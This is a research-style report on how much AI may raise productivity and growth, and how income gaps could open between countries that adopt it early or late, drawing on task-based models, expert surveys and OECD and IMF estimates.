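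Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, measured how inaccurate Hulten's rule is when changes are large. They found that the shift in spending towards sectors with slow productivity growth reduced American TFP growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points. In the opposite case, an essential input such as oil becomes scarce. Marginal Revolution's *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017) points out that oil prices rose rapidly before almost all American recessions, although oil is a small part of the economy. Allowing for bottlenecks almost tripled Baqaee and Farhi's estimate of how much the oil shocks of the 1970s cost the world. A country that came to depend on AI and then lost access to it might likewise lose more than it had gained.

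The effect on TFP depends on how much AI lowers the cost of the tasks it does. The table shows how TFP changes as that saving grows in the extreme scenario, where AI does 30% of the tasks that people did before, or 18% of the economy by cost.

| AI's productivity on those tasks compared with people's | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times (the extreme scenario) | 15% | 13% | 11% |
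| 10 times | 51% | 30% | 19% |
| 100 times | 129% | 42% | 22% |
| Free | No limit | 49% | 22% |

Bottlenecks make little difference to the published task-based forecasts. They take only two or three percentage points off the gain in the extreme scenario, and the savings in Acemoglu's and in Aghion and Bunel's forecasts are smaller. Bottlenecks matter far more if AI can do office work a hundred times as cheaply as people. With an elasticity of 0.5, going from ten times as cheaply to a hundred times adds only 12 percentage points to the gain. Widening the range of tasks would add much more. If AI did all of the country's management, professional, sales and office work for free, the gain at that elasticity would be about 156%.

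Korinek and colleagues used an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which comes from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates range from below one to above one. They also used 0.5 for substitution between two instances of the same task, which seems too low. A contract reviewed by AI is surely a closer substitute for one reviewed by a lawyer than for a haircut. If the value is too low, firms would switch to AI more readily than they do in the model, and the gains would be somewhat larger.

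### Inputs from older models

Acemoglu based his forecast on experiments with early AI tools and on 2023 ratings of which tasks language models could speed up. Models have become far more capable since then. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, compares his forecast with a later one from Anthropic that uses the same formula. The two forecasts use nearly the same share of tasks and the same labour share, and the whole gap between them comes from the saving on each task.

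Anthropic's researchers used conversations with its chatbot, Claude, to estimate how much AI reduces the cost of a task. Korinek and colleagues report the saving as 1.6 in logs, so a task costs a fifth of what it did. Their own scenarios start from field trials and leading firms, where the gain was about a quarter as large. Their caution was probably right, because a conversation does not include the time its user later spends checking and correcting the answer. If the saving did reach 1.6, the gain in TFP in the substantial scenario would rise from 3% to about 8%.

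Acemoglu thinks the experiments overstate the savings, because they covered tasks that AI can learn easily. Many other tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success. Accounting for these harder tasks lowered his forecast to 0.53%.

This is a fair point about any one model, but the savings also grow as the technology improves, and steam engines looked just as unimportant in 1800. According to Jones and Tonetti, the productivity of American machines has historically grown at least five percentage points a year faster than that of the people who work with them. If AI started with a saving of 27% and its productivity outgrew workers' at that rate, the saving would reach about 55% in ten years, doubling Acemoglu's forecast.

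The share of work that people do with AI has also begun to grow. Korinek and colleagues used data on how people use Claude and a Census Bureau survey of firms to estimate that AI affected 14% of tasks in mid-2026. They assumed that people used it on a tenth of the instances of those tasks, or 1.4% of the economy's work. With savings of 26% to 36% on each instance, that implies a TFP gain of 0.25% to 0.4%, roughly half of what Acemoglu forecast for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel's 30% is still about twenty times the 1.4% in mid-2026, and Americans reach it by 2030 only in the extreme scenario.

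## Expert forecasts and early data on AI and growth

A task-based forecast depends on a few inputs that economists partly guess, such as the share of tasks worth automating. Economists can also ask well-informed people how fast they expect the economy to grow, and look for AI's effects in existing data. These include company figures on who uses AI, data from the month in 2023 when Italy lost access to ChatGPT, and national productivity statistics.

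### A survey of economists, AI experts and superforecasters

The most detailed survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly from a tournament on geopolitical questions. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid the experts $100 an hour.

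They described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. With slow progress, it can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. With rapid progress, it outperforms people at most mental and physical work, and robots can help in any home or factory. Moderate progress lies in between. The economists gave a 39% chance to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. Everyone then forecast American GDP growth, overall and under each scenario.

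| Median forecast of yearly growth, % | Overall, 2025–29 | Overall, 2045–49 | If progress is rapid, 2025–29 | If progress is rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The overall forecasts are close to recent American growth, though above the 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect over the medium term. The economists forecast 2.5% growth overall and 3.5% if AI progresses rapidly. Over twenty years, growth at the higher rate would make the economy about a fifth larger than growth at the lower one.

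In Karger and colleagues' survey, most of the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes remained even when everyone assumed the same AI capabilities, so better AI models will not settle it by themselves. For 2045–49 with rapid AI progress, the economists' typical low estimate of growth was 1% a year and their typical high estimate was 7%. These results suggest the opposite of the economist Tom Cunningham's argument that forecasters mostly agree about economics and differ over how capable AI will become.

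The forecasts for each scenario will also stay useful for longer than the overall forecasts. Someone who has become more confident of rapid progress since early 2026 has a reason to raise the overall forecast from 2.5% towards the 3.3% forecast for rapid progress, but no obvious reason to change the 3.3%.

### How much weight surveys deserve

We can't judge forecasts of how a general-purpose technology will affect growth by their past accuracy, as we can with weather forecasts, because there have been only a few such technologies and nobody surveyed experts systematically when they arrived. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved fairly quickly, and their skill may not carry over to forecasting growth in 2050.

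The economists explained their cautious forecasts partly by citing past growth rates, adoption lags and earlier general-purpose technologies. Their answers draw on much the same history as the studies of steam and electricity, so the survey does not independently confirm those studies.

The sample is also a problem. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. Respondents were younger, more often European and less widely published than those invited, and only two of the 69 economists in the final sample came from the group of well-known economists. Giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of economist changed the results little, but the researchers could not correct for people who answered because they already had strong views about AI.

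A survey like this is still good evidence of which claims are unusual among experts and what the experts disagree about. It will become more informative after 2030, when researchers can compare its forecasts for that year with what happened.

The Financial Times published a smaller survey in October 2026. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that the survey covered 94 economists in Asia, the United States and Europe. Of these, 54% expected many or nearly all G20 economies to make significant gains in growth and productivity from AI over ten years. Most did not expect lasting mass unemployment, but some worried that developing countries with poor infrastructure would fall further behind.

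The 54% is about 51 people, and in a random survey this small, chance alone could move the figure by ten points either way. The figure also doesn't measure the size of the gains, since one economist may call 0.3 points of extra growth significant while another may expect 3. The Clark Center, which regularly polls leading economists, left the size similarly undefined when it asked whether AI would cause a "substantial increase" in the growth of income per person in the United States and Western Europe. According to Karger and colleagues, most of its economists agreed about the direction of the effect on productivity but were unsure of its size.

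A country can gain from AI and still fall behind. Semafor's *Economists expect AI to boost US productivity* (2026) reports on an earlier Financial Times survey of 183 people in China, Europe and the United States, in which only 21% thought the American lead in productivity would shrink. The October result is consistent with this, because most G20 economies could grow faster while the United States speeds up by at least as much.

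An economist who gives rapid AI progress a 14% chance could reasonably forecast 2.5% growth and still call for immediate action on AI's economic effects. Hundreds of economists called for such action in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). A Chinese report, 中财网's *200经济学家集体警告* (2026), adds that 16 Nobel laureates signed the statement and that the signatories thought AI might, within ten years, bring a larger and much faster change than the Industrial Revolution.

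### The dispute over double-digit growth

Many people who build AI expect much faster growth than the survey's medians. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects some of their predictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, has said that AI could raise growth to about 10% to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30% or more within the decade. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advised people to plan for the economy doubling in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year.

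These predictions follow from ordinary growth theory. At present, a country that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to work with them, so each extra machine adds less. If machines could do all the work, output would grow in proportion to the stock of machines:

growth rate = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wears out each year

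Suppose machines do all the work in a country that invests a fifth of its output, and 5% of its machines wear out each year. If a dollar's worth of machines produces 33 cents a year, roughly the ratio in rich countries today, the economy would grow only 1.6% a year. If it produces a dollar a year, growth would be 15%. Full automation is therefore not enough for double-digit growth, because machines must also produce a lot for what they cost. If AI takes over research as well, machines keep getting better and growth can keep accelerating.

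Moll and Imas, both economists, accept that this could happen in theory and think that an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because it would require five things at once. AI would have to automate work quickly across the whole economy. People would have to keep spending heavily on whatever it automates. There would have to be buyers for the output and firms willing to invest in producing it. The damage from AI-driven cyberattacks would have to stay small relative to the gain. Finally, AI would have to automate research and make technology improve explosively.

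They suggest first deciding how rich we expect to be in fifteen years, then working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in that time grows by 4.7% a year, and one that grows tenfold grows by 16.6%. The last column below uses the same arithmetic to show how much poorer than the leader a country would be if it followed the same path five years behind, once the leader had grown at that rate for five years.

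| Leader's growth, % a year | Leader's income after 15 years (today = 1) | Shortfall of a country five years behind, % |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 9 |
| 4.7 | 2 | 21 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 38 |
| 16.6 | 10 | 54 |
| 30 | 51 | 73 |

Moll and Imas are sceptical of double-digit growth and think 4% to 5% is a much more reasonable baseline, though they do not call it a forecast. That makes them more optimistic than the surveyed economists, who expected 3.3% to 3.5% even with rapid progress. Their baseline is just below the 5.4% that Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario reaches in its last year. They have also bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They could win the bet even if their argument is wrong, for example if growth peaked at 12%.

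The best reply to them starts from their own view of AI's capabilities. An AI that is better than people at most work could do much of the redesign and training that delayed the gains from electricity, so that delay may be a poor guide to how long AI's gains will take. If robots can also do physical work, fewer tasks would hold growth back. Households also wouldn't need to buy all the extra output, because for a while firms could use it to build more machines.

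This makes double-digit growth plausible at some point, but the case for the next 10 to 15 years is weaker. Firms would still have to build enormous numbers of power stations, chip factories and robots, and some customers will still prefer a human nurse or teacher. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who reviewed the arguments for explosive growth, gave it about even odds by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2100, so both pairs could be right. The superforecasters surveyed had medians close to the economists' but gave more weight to growth above 10% if progress is rapid, even by 2030. A government could reasonably plan for growth of 2% to 5% while taking seriously a small chance of much more.

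### Which countries use AI

AI companies publish the most up-to-date figures on use by country. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) introduced an index that divides a country's share of conversations with Claude by its share of the working-age population. A country with 2% of the conversations and 1% of the working-age population scores 2. In a sample of a million conversations from 2025, Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.57, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Because the index compares shares, India's score would stay the same if use doubled in every country.

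Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, compared more recent figures from three companies.

| Company | What it publishes | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Use of Claude per 100,000 working-age people | 5–12 February 2026 |
| Microsoft | Share of working-age people who use any of several generative AI tools | First quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | Each country's rank by consumer ChatGPT messages per person | 2025 |

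Murugan and colleagues also calculated each country's exposure to AI, meaning how much of its workers' time AI could save in the jobs they do. Exposure ranged from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, and all three companies' measures were higher in more exposed countries. On average, countries with 0.10 more exposure used Claude twelve times as much, and the share of their people using any AI tool was 19 percentage points higher.

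On those trends, moving from Burundi's exposure to Luxembourg's would multiply use of Claude by roughly 300 but raise the share of people using AI by about 44 percentage points. The gap looks far larger by Anthropic's measure because it counts how much people use one product, which is especially popular with programmers, while Microsoft counts someone who asks a single question the same as someone who uses AI all day. OpenAI's ranks don't show how far apart countries are, so the country in twentieth place might use ChatGPT half as much as the leader or a tenth as much.

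Much of the gap reflects what people do for a living. Office and other knowledge work makes up 61% of employment in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique, and the share of white-collar workers accounts for 91% of the variation in exposure between countries. A Mozambican farmer may currently lose very little by not using a chatbot. Treating American use as the counterfactual for Mozambique would repeat the mistake of expecting British factories to use as much electricity as American ones when electricity cost them 50% more.

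We also need more than a usage rate to estimate output. In Acemoglu's formula, the gain depends on the share of work that people do with AI and the cost saving on that work. Suppose 30% of adults use AI in each of two countries. In one, they mostly ask for recipes and help with homework, while in the other, they use it for a tenth of their paid work and cut the cost of that work by a quarter. Only the second country's companies would gain much.

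*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. AI was in use at 69% of their firms, and more than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

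The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, with output 0.8% higher and employment 0.7% lower. That is almost half a percentage point a year, well above Acemoglu's forecast, but most of the executives had seen no effect from AI yet. About half of the expected gain comes from employing fewer people, and that half adds to national income only if those people find work elsewhere.

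European statistics show much lower use. *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026) reports that 20% of firms in the European Union used AI, up from 8.7% two years earlier. The rate was 52% among large firms and 17% among small ones, and about ten times higher in the leading member states than in those furthest behind. Much of the gap between 69% and 20% probably comes from which firms the researchers surveyed and what they counted as use. Comparing countries with figures from different surveys could easily suggest a gap that does not exist.

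### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy provided the closest thing to an experiment in losing access to AI. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until 28 April. Because the order was sudden and unrelated to the state of the Italian economy, economists could compare Italians with people in similar countries before and after it.

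In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. Searches for ways around the block rose sharply, as did use of Tor, software that hides a user's location.

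*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same economists, used data on more than 36,000 users and reached different results. For a short time after Italy banned the chatbot, less experienced developers there wrote more and better code, possibly because they no longer wasted time on its mistakes. Experienced developers became less productive at routine work. Because the results differ so much between two papers on the same ban, they are a poor basis for estimating a national loss.

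*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), by Jeremy Bertomeu and co-authors, found that shares in Italian firms more exposed to generative AI returned about 9% less than shares in less exposed firms. That gap is too large to be the cost of Italy's month-long ban on ChatGPT, since a firm worth fifteen times its yearly profit would lose less than 1% of its value even if it earned nothing for a month. Investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter regulation, or the more exposed firms' shares may have done worse for unrelated reasons.

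These studies are weak evidence of what a country would lose by missing AI for years. The ban lasted four weeks, which is too short for firms to reorganise, and many Italians could get around it. Other AI tools, including one that writes code, remained available. The free version of ChatGPT was also far weaker than today's models, and few companies had built their work around it. Suddenly losing AI would probably do more damage now, especially to companies that have given up their older ways of working.

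### A regression on twenty countries

In *Forecasting AI-Era Productivity*, Shin and Kang (2026) examined whether productivity grew faster in countries that used more AI, with data on twenty OECD economies for 2018 to 2023. AI adoption alone accounted for 31% of the variation in total factor productivity growth. They then added a measure of "convergence capacity," people's ability to evaluate AI's output and combine it with their own knowledge. When they allowed AI's effect to depend on this measure, the share rose to 86%.

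Shin and Kang's main example compares South Korea and Denmark. Both had an adoption rate of 28%, but total factor productivity grew by 0.48% a year in Korea and 1.82% in Denmark. Shin and Kang attribute the difference to Korean schools and companies that reward quick, correct answers over critical thinking.

Almost all of the gap between Denmark and Korea must have causes other than AI. The gap adds up to about 7% of output over five years, while Korinek and colleagues' figures for American use of AI in mid-2026, when the technology was much better and more widely used, imply a total gain of 0.25% to 0.4%. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, near the end of the period. The pandemic fell in the middle of the period and affected countries very differently.

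The 86% is also weaker evidence than it appears. Shin and Kang built their measure of convergence capacity from statistics on education and institutions, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet validated a direct test of it. Countries with good schools and honest governments may have faster productivity growth with or without AI, so a measure that captures those advantages would fit the data well even if AI did nothing. The sample is also only twenty countries, and leaving out Korea alone raises the share that adoption by itself accounts for from 31% to 51%. The estimated interaction between AI and convergence capacity is imprecise, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 0.057.

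Shin and Kang offer their analysis as a source of hypotheses and do not claim to show cause and effect. Critical thinking may well matter for using AI, as good management did for using computers. Testing this would require comparing similar firms or workers within a country, much as Bloom and colleagues compared American multinationals with others in Europe.

### Productivity statistics so far

National figures slightly support the optimists. Hazan cites researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, who estimated that American labour productivity was about 1.9% above its 2015–19 trend about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. That is an extra 0.7 percentage points of growth a year.

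AI probably did not cause most of this. The estimated gain of 0.25% to 0.4% by mid-2026 is at most about a fifth of the 1.9%, and people were using AI less when the St. Louis researchers made their estimate. AI could account for more only if it saved far more on each task than the field trials suggest. US productivity also grew slowly between 2015 and 2019, which makes that trend easy to exceed.

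Growth accounting attributes much more growth to digital technology. According to Hazan, a study by Bontadini and colleagues found that software and AI accounted for about half of the 2% yearly growth in American labour productivity between 2017 and 2024. But the estimate covers all kinds of software, and the period began more than five years before ChatGPT's release. Like other growth accounting, the estimate also includes the return on capital. The study is therefore stronger evidence that software contributed to American growth than that generative AI did.

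Economists disagree about how much AI investment added to GDP. The Council of Economic Advisers put the contribution at 1.3% a year in the first half of 2025, while Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, called it "basically zero" for 2025. Imports probably explain much of the difference, because an estimate that counts only investment will be much larger than one that also subtracts imports. When an American company fills a data centre with $1 billion of foreign chips, investment rises by $1 billion, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports, so GDP does not change.

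Macroeconomists also see spending on AI as a risk to growth. In a survey of 30 November 2026, described in Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), they expected American growth to continue and most often placed the start of the next recession in 2029 or later. They thought the most likely cause would be a collapse in AI spending. The largest cloud companies plan to invest $500 billion more than they did in 2026, so cutting those plans could lower American GDP even if AI were making workers more productive.

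## Published estimates of AI growth gaps between countries

Published estimates of what a country would lose by falling behind in AI range from about 1% of its income to 80%. The people who made them disagree about how powerful AI will become, and they also define falling behind differently. To compare the figures, we need to know what each author counts as missing AI, what they assume people would use instead, whether they assume the country ever catches up, and who paid for the work.

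### The European Union five years late

Implement Consulting Group based its estimates of an 8% gain in EU GDP with wide adoption, and 2% with a five-year delay, on a method from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. It took 39 work activities, such as getting information or handling paperwork, and estimated how much of each generative AI could do. From these estimates it calculated that AI would help people in 61% of European jobs, leave 32% unaffected and take over much of the work in the other 7%. Most of the 8% gain comes from people in the first group getting more done in the same time.

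The consultants assumed that adoption would start slowly, speed up, then slow again, with half of businesses using generative AI by the mid-2030s and nearly all of them after 20 to 25 years. The 8% is therefore the gain at the halfway point, in the year when adoption grows fastest.

The 2% fits the same curve moved five years to the right. If the gain is proportional to adoption, it levels off at about 16% of GDP, and a standard S-curve through the consultants' figures is:

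gain in year *t* = 16% ÷ (1 + 7^((10 − *t*)/5))

This gives 8% in year ten and 2% in year five, so a country five years behind would be at 2% in year ten. Its steepest rise is 1.6 points a year, close to the consultants' peak-year figure of 1.4 points.

The table shows how much the six-point gap depends on that curve and on the year. In every row, a country that adopts on time gains 8% by year ten.

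| Path of the gain | Gap from a five-year delay in year 5, points | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 | Year 25 | Total loss, years of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve that levels off at 16% | 1.7 | 6 | 6 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Steady rise to 16% over twenty years | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Steady rise to 8% over ten years, then no more | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Fast start that slows and levels off at 10.7% | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

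With the same 8%, the delay costs between 2.7 and 6 points of GDP in year ten. On the consultants' own curve, the gap peaks at about 7 points in year 13 and nearly closes by year 25. The total loss is about 80% of one year's GDP, which a permanent six-point loss would exceed within fourteen years.

The consultants also write that AI would leave Europe with "a permanently higher growth rate", which would mean that if Europe adopted AI late, it would never catch up. But the steps they describe produce a gradual, one-time rise in output per worker, so their figures support only a temporary gap.

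In one published forecast, the American economy goes from 16% larger than the EU's in 2023 to 23% larger in 2034, with AI adding 9% to American GDP and 8% to Europe's. If AI added 9% to both, the American economy would still be about 22% larger, so AI explains only one of the seven points. Population matters more, since the World Bank expects the EU's working-age population to fall by 7% over the period while America's rises by 1%. That alone would widen the gap from 16% to about 26% if output moved in step with the number of workers. A five-year delay in Europe's adoption of AI would raise the 2034 gap from 23% to about 30%.

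The consultants assume that European businesses get none of the gains from generative AI until they adopt it. They acknowledge that ordinary GDP forecasts already allow for some gains from new technology, and that generative AI may replace part of those gains instead of adding to them. Europe might therefore get some of the 8% in other ways even if it adopted generative AI late.

Google, which commissioned the study, sells AI to European businesses, and the consultants' recommendations include fewer barriers to digital trade across the Atlantic. The consultants state that Google supplied no company data and does not endorse the estimates, although they relied on outside data that Google gave them. The 8% estimate amounts to about 0.8 percentage points of growth a year, close to Aghion and Bunel's independent middle estimate of 0.7. The six-point gap is more suspect, because the consultants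 reported it for a year when it is close to its largest.

### The White House and the "Great Divergence"

The Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will separate rich countries from the rest as the Industrial Revolution did. Its report combines nine forecasts of what AI will add to American or world GDP with rankings of countries by AI investment, computing power and AI use, and it ends with the Trump administration's AI policies. It does not estimate how much poorer any country would be without AI.

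Hanson's 45% in the Council's table is a yearly growth rate, unlike the other eight forecasts. A note under the table explains this, but the column still shows it next to the 20% to 45% that Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues forecast over ten years, which makes them look similar. The table below converts the forecasts with a fixed horizon, including those by the consultancies Oxford Economics and PwC, to the same units. For Hanson's forecast, the table assumes growth of 2% a year without AI.

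| Forecast | Rise in the level of GDP | Horizon, years | Extra growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9–1.6% | 10 | 0.1–0.2 |
| Oxford Economics | 1.8–4% | 8 | 0.2–0.5 |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% | 10 | 0.7 |
| PwC | 1–15% | 10 | 0.1–1.4 |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 20–45% | 10 | 1.8–3.8 |
| Hanson | About 3,300% | 10 | 43 |

After ten years, the economy in Hanson's model is about 34 times as large as it would have been without AI. The Council's text gives PwC's range as 8% to 15%, but its table gives 1% to 15%.

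The Council treats the AI investment of early 2025 as evidence against the lowest forecasts, but this compares what companies spend on AI with what they will get from it. Investment on this scale could earn the return investors hope for and still produce gains not far from those forecasts. Suppose American companies spend an extra 1.3% of GDP on AI equipment every year, a fifth of the equipment goes out of date each year, and it earns the hoped-for 10% return. The stock of equipment settles at 6.5% of GDP and adds about 2% to GDP. But 1.3 points of that go on replacing old equipment, which leaves people with about 0.65% more to spend.

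The Council also compares growth in the G7 with growth in Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Between the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, Pax Silica members grew by an average of 2.5% a year, while the G7 averaged 1.1%. The Council finds this unsurprising because the members share a "forward-looking view" of technology.

The partnership cannot have caused this growth. Qatar, for example, signed in January 2026, after the period had ended. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates also depend largely on oil and gas and have fast-growing populations, which raise total GDP regardless of their AI policies. Japan belongs to both groups. A fair test would compare members with similar countries outside the partnership, before and after they joined, but the partnership is too new for that.

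### Country estimates from the OECD

Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, have made the most useful estimates for comparing countries. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) starts from the task-based formula, estimates AI's gains for each industry in each country, and puts the results into a model of world trade with 76 economies and 45 industries. It measures real income per person, which rises when imports get cheaper as well as when a country produces more.

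*Global trade linkages and the cross-country distribution of the gains from AI*, by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, forecasts how many businesses in each country will use AI in ten years. It starts from each country's present rate of serious business use and assumes this will rise as use of an earlier technology did. Electricity gives the slow path, computers and the internet the medium one, and mobile phones the fast one. On the medium path, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in income per person, with Mexico and Colombia near the bottom of the range and Luxembourg, Switzerland and the United States near the top. On the fast path, the best-placed countries gain just under 1.2 points.

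After ten years on the medium path, AI would make the country that gains most almost 10% richer and the one that gains least 1% richer. This nine-point gap does not measure the cost of adopting AI late, because Mexico would gain less than Luxembourg even if its firms adopted AI just as quickly. Mexico has fewer banks and software companies to use it.

The forecasts for countries with little AI are also sensitive to small errors in estimates of current use. Filippucci and colleagues estimate that 7% of Irish businesses and 0.2% of Mexican ones used AI for core work in 2024. If both countries follow the same standard S-curve and Ireland reaches 50% in ten years, Mexico would reach only 2.6%. If the true Mexican figure for 2024, which is hard to measure, were 0.4%, the forecast would nearly double to 5.1%. For countries without comparable surveys, the researchers predicted the 2024 figure from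 digital infrastructure, skills and innovation, so part of the estimated gap comes from assuming that countries weak in these areas will use little AI.

One experiment comes closer than any other estimate to measuring the cost of missing AI. In each run, one country doesn't adopt AI for ten years while all the others do. When it is the one left out, the median OECD country gains only about 0.03 percentage points of growth a year, or 0.3% over the decade. If adopting AI would have added 0.5 points a year, going without it lowers the country's income in year ten by between 4% and 5%.

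A country that doesn't use AI gains from cheaper imports but loses from cheaper exports. Suppose a small country imports €100 million of accounting services a year and exports €80 million of legal research, and AI lowers the world price of both by 20%. If its firms don't use AI, it saves €20 million on imports and earns €16 million less from exports, so it ends up €4 million better off. If its law firms use AI and cut their costs by 20%, they free €16 million worth of staff and offices for other work, and the country gains €20 million in total.

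A country that exported more of these services than it imported would be worse off than if nobody had invented AI, unless its own firms used AI. Filippucci and colleagues find that firms lose the most ground in small open economies such as Ireland and Luxembourg, in countries such as Britain and Israel that specialise in services AI can do, and among commodity exporters. Mann's finding that importers did better than exporters as computers got cheaper may not carry over to AI, because the importing countries she studied used the computers they bought, while the country in this experiment only buys things that others have made with AI.

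Firms might also learn from foreign suppliers that already use AI. Filippucci and colleagues found a modest effect when they based it on how ideas spread through patents. They also tried an effect about six times as strong, chosen for illustration rather than estimated. Mexico's gain then tripled and Chile's, Costa Rica's and Colombia's rose by 40% to 90%, but the order of countries hardly changed.

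Coefficient Giving cites an International Monetary Fund (IMF) scenario in which high AI adoption raises GDP in sub-Saharan Africa by about 4% over ten years. That is about 0.4 percentage points a year, well within the OECD's range. Chaar and colleagues also think poor countries may gain less because they have few knowledge-intensive services. If the IMF's scenario is right and AI remains mostly a tool for office work, such a country could lose at most about 4% of GDP in ten years by missing AI.

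Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues (2025), economists at the World Trade Organization, built four scenarios that differ in how much the less-prepared economies catch up. Comparing the same country across scenarios measures the cost of lagging better than comparing Mexico with Luxembourg, because each country is compared with itself. In their model, AI also makes trade cheaper, which benefits countries that export little AI-assisted work.

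### Models in which poor countries fall behind

A poor country might lose from AI, at least for a time, rather than just gain less than rich countries. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) models AI as robots that can replace workers. Firms in rich countries use more robots from the start because their workers cost more and they already have more of the other equipment that robots work with. Rich countries therefore gain more when robots improve, and investors move money there from poor countries. In the model, the poor country's GDP falls for a time, even though it can buy the same robots as rich countries.

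A country's GDP can fall while its income rises. Suppose investors move $100 million from a country where it earns 8% to one where it earns 12%. The first country's GDP falls by about $8 million, but if the investors live there, they now receive $12 million from abroad. The country's total income rises by $4 million, although its workers may earn less because they have fewer machines to work with.

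Alonso and colleagues also considered robots that replace only unskilled workers. In that case, poor countries' exports become cheaper relative to their imports, and their GDP may be permanently lower. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that the model's long-run gain for the United States ranges from 4.7% to 19.5%, and is highest when AI replaces unskilled workers.

Present-day AI mostly helps with office work, which is skilled. By the same reasoning, it should make office services cheaper relative to garments and crops, which would help countries that sell those goods. The risk of permanent loss therefore comes from cheap, capable robots rather than chatbots.

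Coefficient Giving also assumes capable robots, and its estimate is the largest. In its central scenario, growth in the leading countries rises from 2% to 18% a year over fifteen years. Poorer countries get the same acceleration ten years later, and after 25 years their people are about a fifth as rich as they would have been without the delay.

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, the technical note behind the estimate, derives the lag from costs. A firm gives a task to a machine once that is cheaper than paying a person. If machine costs fall at the same rate everywhere, then:

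lag = years that machine costs take to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

Suppose people do a certain task for $1 in a rich country and $0.50 in a poor one. A machine that does the task for $1 in the rich country costs $5 per task in the poor one, because of expensive loans, unreliable power and a lack of engineers. When the machine breaks even in the rich country, it still costs ten times as much as a worker in the poor one. Its cost has to halve about 3.3 times before firms there will buy it. If it halves every three years, they will buy it about ten years after firms in the rich country do.

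The lag then turns into an income gap:

gap = *e*^(extra growth × lag)

With 16 points of extra growth and a ten-year lag, the gap is *e*^1.6, or 4.95. The table shows the gap when either number is smaller. Two rows use Latham-Proença's figures for an economy in which machines take over only part of the work people do now. The last two use growth rates from earlier in this report, one for an economy that doubles in fifteen years and the other from the economists' forecast for the late 2040s if AI progresses rapidly.

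| Growth in the leading countries, % a year | Gap from a one-year lag | Five-year lag | Ten-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (machines do all the work) | 1.17 times | 2.23 | 4.95 |
| 12.1 (three quarters of it) | 1.11 | 1.66 | 2.75 |
| 7.7 (half of it) | 1.06 | 1.33 | 1.77 |
| 4.7 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 1.31 |
| 3.5 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.16 |

The fivefold gap needs both 18% growth and a ten-year lag, and there are reasons to doubt each of them.

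The 18% growth rate comes from a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In the model, a dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents a year and loses 10 cents of its value, and people invest 56% of everything the economy produces. If they invested 25%, about what many countries invest now, growth would be only 2.5% a year. People might well invest more if machines could do all the work, but the fivefold gap depends on their investing more than half their income.

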